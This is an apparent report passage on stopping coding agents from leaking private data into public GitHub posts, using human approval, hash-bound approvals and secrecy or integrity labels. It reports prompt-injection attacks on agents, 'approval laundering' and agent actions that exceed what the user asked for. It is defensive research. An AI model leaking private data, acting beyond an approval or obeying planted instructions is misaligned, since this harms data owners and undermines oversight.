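|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
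| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show where the data came from | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers given better information approved less than half as large a share of forbidden actions, but even with the best screen they approved nearly a quarter. That screen's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on data passing through several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either the best screen or the plain log.

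Real reviewers may do worse than the participants did. Half of the requests in the experiment were forbidden, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas most of an agent's real posts are harmless. On the other hand, a maintainer may spot leaks that a volunteer would miss, because she knows her own customers better than the volunteer knows an invented company.

### Binding the approval to the text

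An approval should cover only what the reviewer read. A text can change before it is posted, for example if the agent revises its comment or pushes another commit to the same branch. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend tying the approval to the exact action and checking again if any details change. They cite research on "approval laundering", in which a system carries out a different action from the one its user approved.

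A project can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes whenever the content does. The system hashes the text, its destination and its intended audience together, and stores the result with the approval. Just before posting, the publishing job calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. It should also check that the audience is still the same, since someone might have made the repository public since the approval.

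Git already does much of this for code. A commit's hash depends on its files, its message and the commits before it, so a reviewer who approves a hash approves all of these. The publishing job then has to push the approved commit. If it pushes the branch's latest commit instead, it could publish one that the agent added after the approval.

GitHub's documentation describes approving a job but no check on the content the job will publish, so the workflow's author has to add one. According to GitHub, the publishing job in GitHub Agentic Workflows cleans the text, adds a footer and replaces temporary identifiers with real issue numbers. These edits are unlikely to add private data, but they change the hash, so an exact comparison with the reviewed text would fail. The author should make these edits before the review where possible and leave out of the comparison anything that GitHub assigns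 only on publication.

### How carefully do people read approval requests?

When Invariant Labs demonstrated its attack through GitHub's MCP server, it said that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. It gave no figures, but several later studies support this.

Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97 per cent. It also found that 62 per cent of users had at some point skipped all permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

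Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have answered so many.

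Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A maintainer protecting her employer's customer list would probably take more care. But the decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

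Smaller studies found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

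Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How much care the practitioners took depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences. The researchers warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. A client that offers to stop asking for approval after the tenth approved comment would make this mistake.

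These prompts covered an agent's actions in general, most of which publish nothing. A project that required approval only for public writes would produce far fewer requests, and each would matter more. Anthropic has some evidence that people respond to this difference, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

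Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared permission systems in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including sending or publishing information.

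The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who reviewed every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when the prompt appeared. Based on the published counts, about 60 per cent of the overreach got through in the group with rules and about 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action, too much for either method to be relied on.

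### Do people notice private data in an agent's text?

There appears to be no published test of whether reviewers notice private data in an agent's commits, pull requests or GitHub comments. The closest evidence is a study of everyday messages, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024). Each of its 300 participants in the United States was given one of six situations, such as replying to a mother's question about work or posting literary news as a book editor. They each wrote a message and then compared it with an agent's version, which contained information most people would consider private in that situation.

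Nearly half of participants (48.0 per cent) preferred the agent's version or considered both good. Participants' own messages disclosed on average 15.7 per cent of the items they later rated as harmful to share. The versions they accepted disclosed 55.0 per cent of these items, or 38.4 per cent if accepting means strictly preferring the agent's version. Only 28.3 per cent of participants rejected the agent's version and gave privacy as a reason. Others rejected it for its tone or style, which protected the information only by chance.

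The researchers deliberately didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. After they listed the sensitive items, the share of participants who raised privacy concerns about delegating tasks to the agent rose from 15.3 to 36.7 per cent. A reviewer who only has to decide whether outsiders may read a text should do better than participants who weren't told to consider privacy. The approval screen should therefore include a direct question about whether the text contains anything confidential, because a general "Approve?" can lead the reviewer to judge whether the comment is helpful and well written.

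Pull requests may also be harder to check than short messages. A participant in Zhang's study had one text to read and knew the private facts behind it, while a reviewer may face hundreds of lines of test data and not know every customer in the billing system. An automated search for customer names and credentials can find some leaks before the reviewer starts, so the reviewer can focus on those a search can't recognise.

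### Do projects have enough reviewers?

Publication approval would often fall to the people who already do merge review, and many of them have less time for review than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

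The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer wrote as many comments as before but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

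Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) did not become a larger share of the company's pull requests, although each developer made more of them. That is mildly reassuring about code quality but irrelevant to confidentiality, since a harmless-looking test that contains a customer's name can work well and give nobody a reason to undo it. The company had a generous AI budget and worked in private repositories, so results might differ for a small open-source project.

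Reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev dataset to study 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

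Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. That reason doesn't apply to publication approval, because an agent that writes better code can still copy a real invoice into a test.

### What does the approval cost in time?

If an agent makes 40 posts a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, reviewing takes 80 minutes a day, about a sixth of one person's working time.

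The delay can be much longer than the reading time. Suppose a task involves five posts, each of which needs approval before the agent can continue, and the reviewer takes three hours to get to each one. The task is delayed by 15 hours, although the reviewer spends only ten minutes reading. Because the wait is 90 times as long as the reading time, faster reading would hardly help.

Two minutes per decision is longer than people typically took in the experiments. At the median pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 40 decisions would take 11 minutes with a short description and 22 minutes with the best screen. If a project allows 80 minutes, its reviewers may finish in 20, having read less than the project assumed.

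Batching, where the reviewer handles several posts together, reduces both burdens. Suppose the reviewer spends half of the two minutes interrupting other work and opening the request, and the other half reading. The 40 daily posts come from eight tasks of five posts each.

| How the reviewer works | Reviewer's time per day | Waiting time for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Handles each post separately | 80 minutes | 15 hours |
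| Handles each task's five posts together | 48 minutes | 3 hours |
| Handles everything in two sessions, at 10:00 and 16:00 | 42 minutes | 7.5 hours on average |

The last figure assumes tasks become ready for review evenly around the clock, so many wait overnight. Going from one batch per task to two large sessions saves the reviewer only six minutes a day but more than doubles the wait.

Batching by task saves 12 hours only if the agent can prepare all five posts in advance. It can usually prepare a branch, a pull request and a summary together. It can't write a follow-up question before a contributor has answered the first one, or respond to test results that arrive only after the code is public. A task that needs two rounds of approval would wait six hours for them, plus however long the contributor takes to answer.

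Reviewing posts in batches could help or hurt a reviewer's attention. If she sees all of a task's posts together, she only has to understand the bug once, and she can notice that one comment names a customer while another mentions the discount, though neither reveals much alone. But a session of 20 posts resembles the long runs of prompts in which Anthropic's testers became less careful, and a button that approves the entire batch would make it easy to approve posts without reading them.

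None of these studies compared batches of different sizes. On this evidence, the safest approach is to group posts by task, keep the groups small and require a separate decision on each post.

### Is unattended work worth more than the approval?

Much of an agent's value comes from working while its user does something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* objects to approval for every action because "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. GitHub's specification for Agentic Workflows rejects manual approval gates because they create bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation.

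Anthropic also reports that people on business plans who use its automated check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. Anthropic sells the product, and early adopters may already be heavier users, so the check may account for only part of the difference.

These arguments are strong against requiring approval for every command, but weaker against requiring it only before publication. The overnight agent could read code, make changes and run tests until 5 a.m. without prompting anyone, as long as it kept its three pull requests as staged writes. A person already planned to review them in the morning. If that person checks them for confidential information before they are posted, the project loses only the few minutes this takes and any automated tests that would have run on GitHub overnight.

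The objection is stronger when the agent's job is to talk to people, because approval before every post delays its replies, much as draft-only output does. The project might reasonably prefer an agent that replies immediately but can read only public code.

In the invented example, approval would work much like the mirror, except that it also covers the reply. GitHub holds the publishing job overnight, and the project shows the agent's branch and comment about the discount in a private channel. In the morning the colleague sees Harcourt's name and rejects both, so the competitor never learns of the discount.

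That outcome depends on the colleague noticing the name. Suppose one post in 200 contains private data, which at 40 posts a day means one every five days. The reviewer spends 400 minutes reading for each leak. If she catches half of them, preventing one leak takes more than 13 hours of review. If she catches only 28 per cent, about the share of Zhang's participants who rejected the agent's message on privacy grounds, it takes nearly 24 hours, and the other 72 per cent of leaks still become public.

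A company might be willing to spend 24 hours of work to keep its negotiated prices from a competitor. But the review time per prevented leak rises as leaks become rarer. When an agent has read only public code, its posts contain almost no private data, yet approving 40 of them still takes 80 minutes.

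## Can approval be limited to runs that have read private data?

To avoid spending review time on harmless posts, a project could let an agent post freely until it reads something private, then block its public writes or hold them for a person to approve. For this to work, the system has to track what the agent has read and control every way the agent can publish.

### Limiting what a run can read

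The simplest version needs no tracking, because a run can't copy from a private repository that its credential can't read. GitHub says the tools in GitHub Agentic Workflows can read only the current repository and public ones by default. To let the agent read other private repositories, a workflow author can supply a token limited to named ones. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends a GitHub App over a personal token.

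An author can narrow the agent's access further with the "allowed-repos" setting, for example to the current repository or to public ones. Without it, the agent can read everything its token allows. A project can also store a broader token under a name that GitHub Agentic Workflows recognises, so the workflow file doesn't have to mention that token. Someone who reads only that file could wrongly conclude that the agent can't read private data.

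If the agent's token covers several repositories, the project can still limit each session to one. Invariant Labs published a sample rule that compares the owner and name of the repository in successive tool calls and raises a violation if they differ. In the invented example, the rule would stop the agent when it moved from the invoice library to the billing repository. The rule doesn't check whether repositories are public or private, so it would also stop an agent from comparing two public libraries, even though neither contains private data.

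*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes a rule based on whether a repository is public or private. A gateway (a program that all the agent's tool calls pass through) marks a session as public once it has read a public issue, and then refuses to let it open a private repository. In a single case study, this rule blocked Invariant Labs' Pac-Man attack before the agent read anything private. It would also block the maintainer's legitimate search for a faulty invoice.

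### Secrecy and integrity labels

With labels, the agent can read private data, but the system restricts what it can do afterwards. A label is information that the system attaches to data and that the model can't change. A secrecy label records who may read the data. An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have written or influenced it.

When an agent combines several sources, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. Suppose the agent has read n sources, and S₁ to Sₙ are the groups of people allowed to read each one. A post with audience R passes the secrecy check only if

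**R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.**

Everyone who can read the post must already be allowed to read every source. Anyone can read a public repository, so a post there fails the check if even one source is private. Integrity works similarly, because a single comment from a stranger makes everything the agent derives from it untrusted.

The table below shows the labels at each step of the invented example. Everything in the public library counts as public and untrusted, and everything in the billing repository counts as private and trusted.

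| Step | Secrecy of the run | Integrity of the run | Can the agent post publicly without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's instructions start the run | Public | Trusted | Yes |
| The agent reads the user's bug report | Public | Untrusted | Yes |
| The agent asks the user which date was wrong | Public | Untrusted | Yes, and the question goes out at once |
| The agent opens the invoice in the billing repository | Private | Untrusted | No |
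| The agent tries to push the branch with the invoice | Private | Untrusted | No, so the system holds it for the colleague |

After the agent opens the invoice, the system would hold even a comment that only thanked the user for the report until someone approved it. The invoice is now part of the text the model works from, and the system can't reliably determine which of the model's words depend on it. The agent should therefore ask its public questions before it opens anything private.

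### What GitHub enforces

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses both kinds of label, but GitHub enforced integrity labels first. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that ranks content by how far the project's maintainers have vouched for it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by text from the project's own members, outside contributors, and then strangers. The workflow's author sets a minimum rank, and a gateway removes anything below it before it reaches the model.

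According to GitHub, the default minimum in public repositories is "approved", which admits text from members but not from strangers. Private repositories have no automatic minimum. A maintainer can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label the workflow recognises, or by giving it a thumbs-up if the project has enabled that option.

This filter keeps out many planted instructions, but it wouldn't have prevented the accidental leak in the example. The bug report was legitimate, so the maintainer would have let it through, and the agent would still have copied the invoice.

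Secrecy labels could catch that mistake. Under the rule GitHub Next describes, an agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's tag and can write only to destinations with the same tag. The public library doesn't have the billing repository's tag, so the write would fail. But GitHub Next also said the system tracked secrecy without enforcing it, and so could not prevent leaks between repositories.

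GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026), in its April 2026 instructions, tells authors to have the output channel accept data from the same private repositories that the agent may read. A maintainer who allowed the billing repository as a source would therefore also allow its contents in the output. If the agent may read all repositories, the channel's check lets everything through.

### The private-to-public setting

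By July 2026, GitHub had designed stricter defaults. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request to the code of GitHub Agentic Workflows, added a "private-to-public-flows" setting that lets workflow authors opt out of them. The pull request mentions one default that forces the use of public repositories and another that checks the destination's visibility, but it doesn't define either. Their names suggest that an agent working in public can normally read only public repositories, and that the gateway now checks who can read the output. A project should test both defaults with a harmless private file before relying on them.

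The setting can be "allow", which turns off both protections, or a list of named servers, which exempts only those servers from the destination check. A workflow in strict mode can use only the list. Neither form sends a doubtful post to a person for review. If the defaults work as their names suggest, the maintainer would have to opt out before her agent could search the billing code, so the protection would already be off when the agent found the invoice.

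GitHub merged the pull request on 12 July, six days after Noma disclosed GitLost, according to the date Levi gives. The pull request doesn't mention GitLost, and the dates alone don't show that the disclosure led to the change.

### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tests labels more thoroughly. Its system, FIDES, checks labels before each tool call and can hide data from the model that plans the work.

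When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the run has so far, FIDES stores the data and gives the model only a placeholder name. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing what it stands for. To learn something about the hidden data, the model can question a second, isolated model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, so little information gets through.

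The researchers tested FIDES with prompt injection attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. When the agents used GPT-4o without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With label checks on, none succeeded against either by their count. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers judged these to be scoring errors or harmless actions that the rules allowed.

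The label checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks. The placeholders helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks, as these completion rates, measured without attacks, show.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
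| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, its travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Fixing a bug from a stranger's report is a similar task, so a coding agent could often hit the same block.

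These results are stronger evidence about planted instructions than about private data. In the tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data and relied on the final check to protect confidential data. The tests did not measure how well an agent works when the system hides private data from it.

### The exception for trusted runs

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version of these checks in GitHub Copilot CLI. GitHub's MCP server labels what the agent reads, as in the table for the invented example. Copilot CLI keeps one label for the whole session and warns the user if a tool call breaks the rules. Under Microsoft's policy, a session that is both untrusted and private can't post publicly on its own, but sessions that read only public or only private repositories continue without interruption.

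A session that has read private data can pass if it is trusted. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages allows any message from a trusted session, even to people who couldn't read the source. Costa and colleagues reason that if no untrusted text has influenced the agent, the disclosure can be assumed to be intentional.

That assumption is reasonable for attacks but not for mistakes. Suppose a system combined this policy with GitHub's integrity levels. The maintainer vouches for the honest bug report, and the library's merged code already counts as trusted. Everything the agent has read is therefore trusted, so the invoice goes out without a warning. A project that wants to prevent accidental leaks should apply the secrecy check to trusted runs too.

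### How many approvals do labels save?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts how often agents on AgentDojo needed a person's approval. It also introduces PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the model the rules so that it can plan with them in mind. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
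|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approval only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks. On a simulated GitLab site, an ordinary agent needed about three approvals per task and PRUDENTIA needed none. Those tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never had to read what other people had written.

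The researchers assumed that a person would approve the legitimate actions and stop the malicious ones. Real reviewers make mistakes, so labels may reduce the number of decisions without making each one reliable.

Much of PRUDENTIA's reduction in approvals may also not apply to preventing leaks. PRUDENTIA lets a user vouch for untrusted data once, so the user can approve an email containing ten tasks instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for private data and rejected it, because whether someone should disclose private information depends heavily on the situation. A run that had read the billing repository would still need a separate decision for each public post.

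The time saved on reviewing for leaks therefore depends on how many runs never read private data. In the earlier example, an agent makes 40 posts a day across eight tasks. If two of those tasks read the billing repository before posting anything, the reviewer now reads 10 posts a day, which takes 20 minutes instead of 80.

If one post in 200 contains private data and all of those come from the billing tasks, one in 50 of the posts she reads contains a leak. If she catches half of them, preventing one leak takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of review, down from more than 13 hours. She might also stay more alert, since she reads fewer harmless posts.

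This saving disappears if the agent searches the billing repository at the start of every task, because every run then counts as private. Permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns of "expand-only drift", in which an agent's permitted scope widens over time and doesn't shrink again. The paper still lists approval that adapts to risk as a direction for research, not an established practice.

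### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same trade-off into a rule that a project can apply without labels. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval.

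The maintainer in the example has given her agent all three. She could remove any one of them.

| Ability removed | What the maintainer changes | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads only text that a maintainer has written or vouched for | Strangers' reports wait for a maintainer |
| Private data | The agent's token covers only the public library | The agent can't look for the fault in billing |
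| Public communication | The system holds the agent's posts for approval | Replies and fixes wait for a reviewer |

Meta also allows an agent's abilities to change during a session, as long as the agent can't complete an attack. The agent could discuss the bug in public first, then lose its ability to post when it opens the billing repository. This gives the project a basic way to limit approval to runs that have read private data, using a single switch instead of labels.

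Meta warns that the rule isn't enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes. If the maintainer removed only untrustworthy input, her setup would satisfy the rule, but the agent could still copy the invoice into a public test.

### Data with the wrong label

A label check fails if private data enters the run with a public label. The most obvious example is the credentials in a project's own automation, which Guan's attacks showed an agent can reach without opening a private repository. Treating the whole machine that runs the workflow as a private source would make almost every run private when the agent uses that machine's files.

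Keeping credentials where the agent can't reach them is a better solution, and secret scanning adds some protection if a key does reach the agent.

Private data can also arrive in the user's own request. Costa and colleagues note that systems typically label the user's messages as trusted and public by default. If the maintainer pasted the invoice into her instructions, a system with that default would let the agent publish it.

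Integrity labels can be wrong too. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved. In the earlier mirror example, a program copied each public issue into a private repository, where an attacker's issue would count as approved, just like a colleague's. To prevent this, the program would have to carry over the original author's level of trust, or a maintainer would have to check each issue first.

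Labels can also get lost between sessions. If an agent saves notes about the invoice in a file and a new session reads them the next day, the system must have stored the secrecy label with the notes. Otherwise the new session could start with a public label and post information that the old one couldn't.

### Posts that avoid the check

The check also has to cover every route to a public page. Microsoft says that its experimental version for Copilot CLI covers only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and none from other MCP servers. Like the secret scan, it could miss a branch that the agent pushes with an ordinary command.

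According to GitHub, such a push would fail by default in GitHub Agentic Workflows because the agent's job has only read access. Any project that uses labels should likewise keep write credentials away from the agent.

Even a check that covers every tool can't prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES controls direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent searches the billing repository and then marks a public bug report as "confirmed", outsiders could guess that a real customer received a wrong invoice. That reveals much less than the invoice would, but it could matter to a company that hasn't yet told its customers about the error.

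### When a public fix depends on private data

Some legitimate tasks, such as the maintainer's bug fix, have to use private information to write public text. Labels can show that the fix depends on an invoice, but not whether it reveals anything confidential, so a harmless one-line correction gets the same label as a test that names the customer.

One option is to limit what the agent learns. With a system like FIDES, the agent could ask the isolated model whether any invoice shows a wrong due date in a month with 31 days. It would get a yes or no and never see the customer's name. The project would have to let that answer through even though it comes from private data. It would also have to limit the number of questions, because seven yes-or-no answers can identify any whole-number discount from 0 to 100 per cent.

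The maintainer could also split her task between two sessions. Ntousakis suggests something similar, opening a separate session when an agent doing confidential work needs public information. The maintainer's private session would search the billing repository and report to her. She would then write one sentence for a public session: "Due dates are wrong when the invoice period includes the 31st."

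The maintainer would have to check only that sentence for private data. The public session could write the fix, invent a customer for the test and reply to the user without further approval, because it would never have seen the invoice. The work would still pause between the two sessions until she was available, so a bug reported at 17:52 might not be fixed until morning. But the public session could still ask the user for more details that evening.
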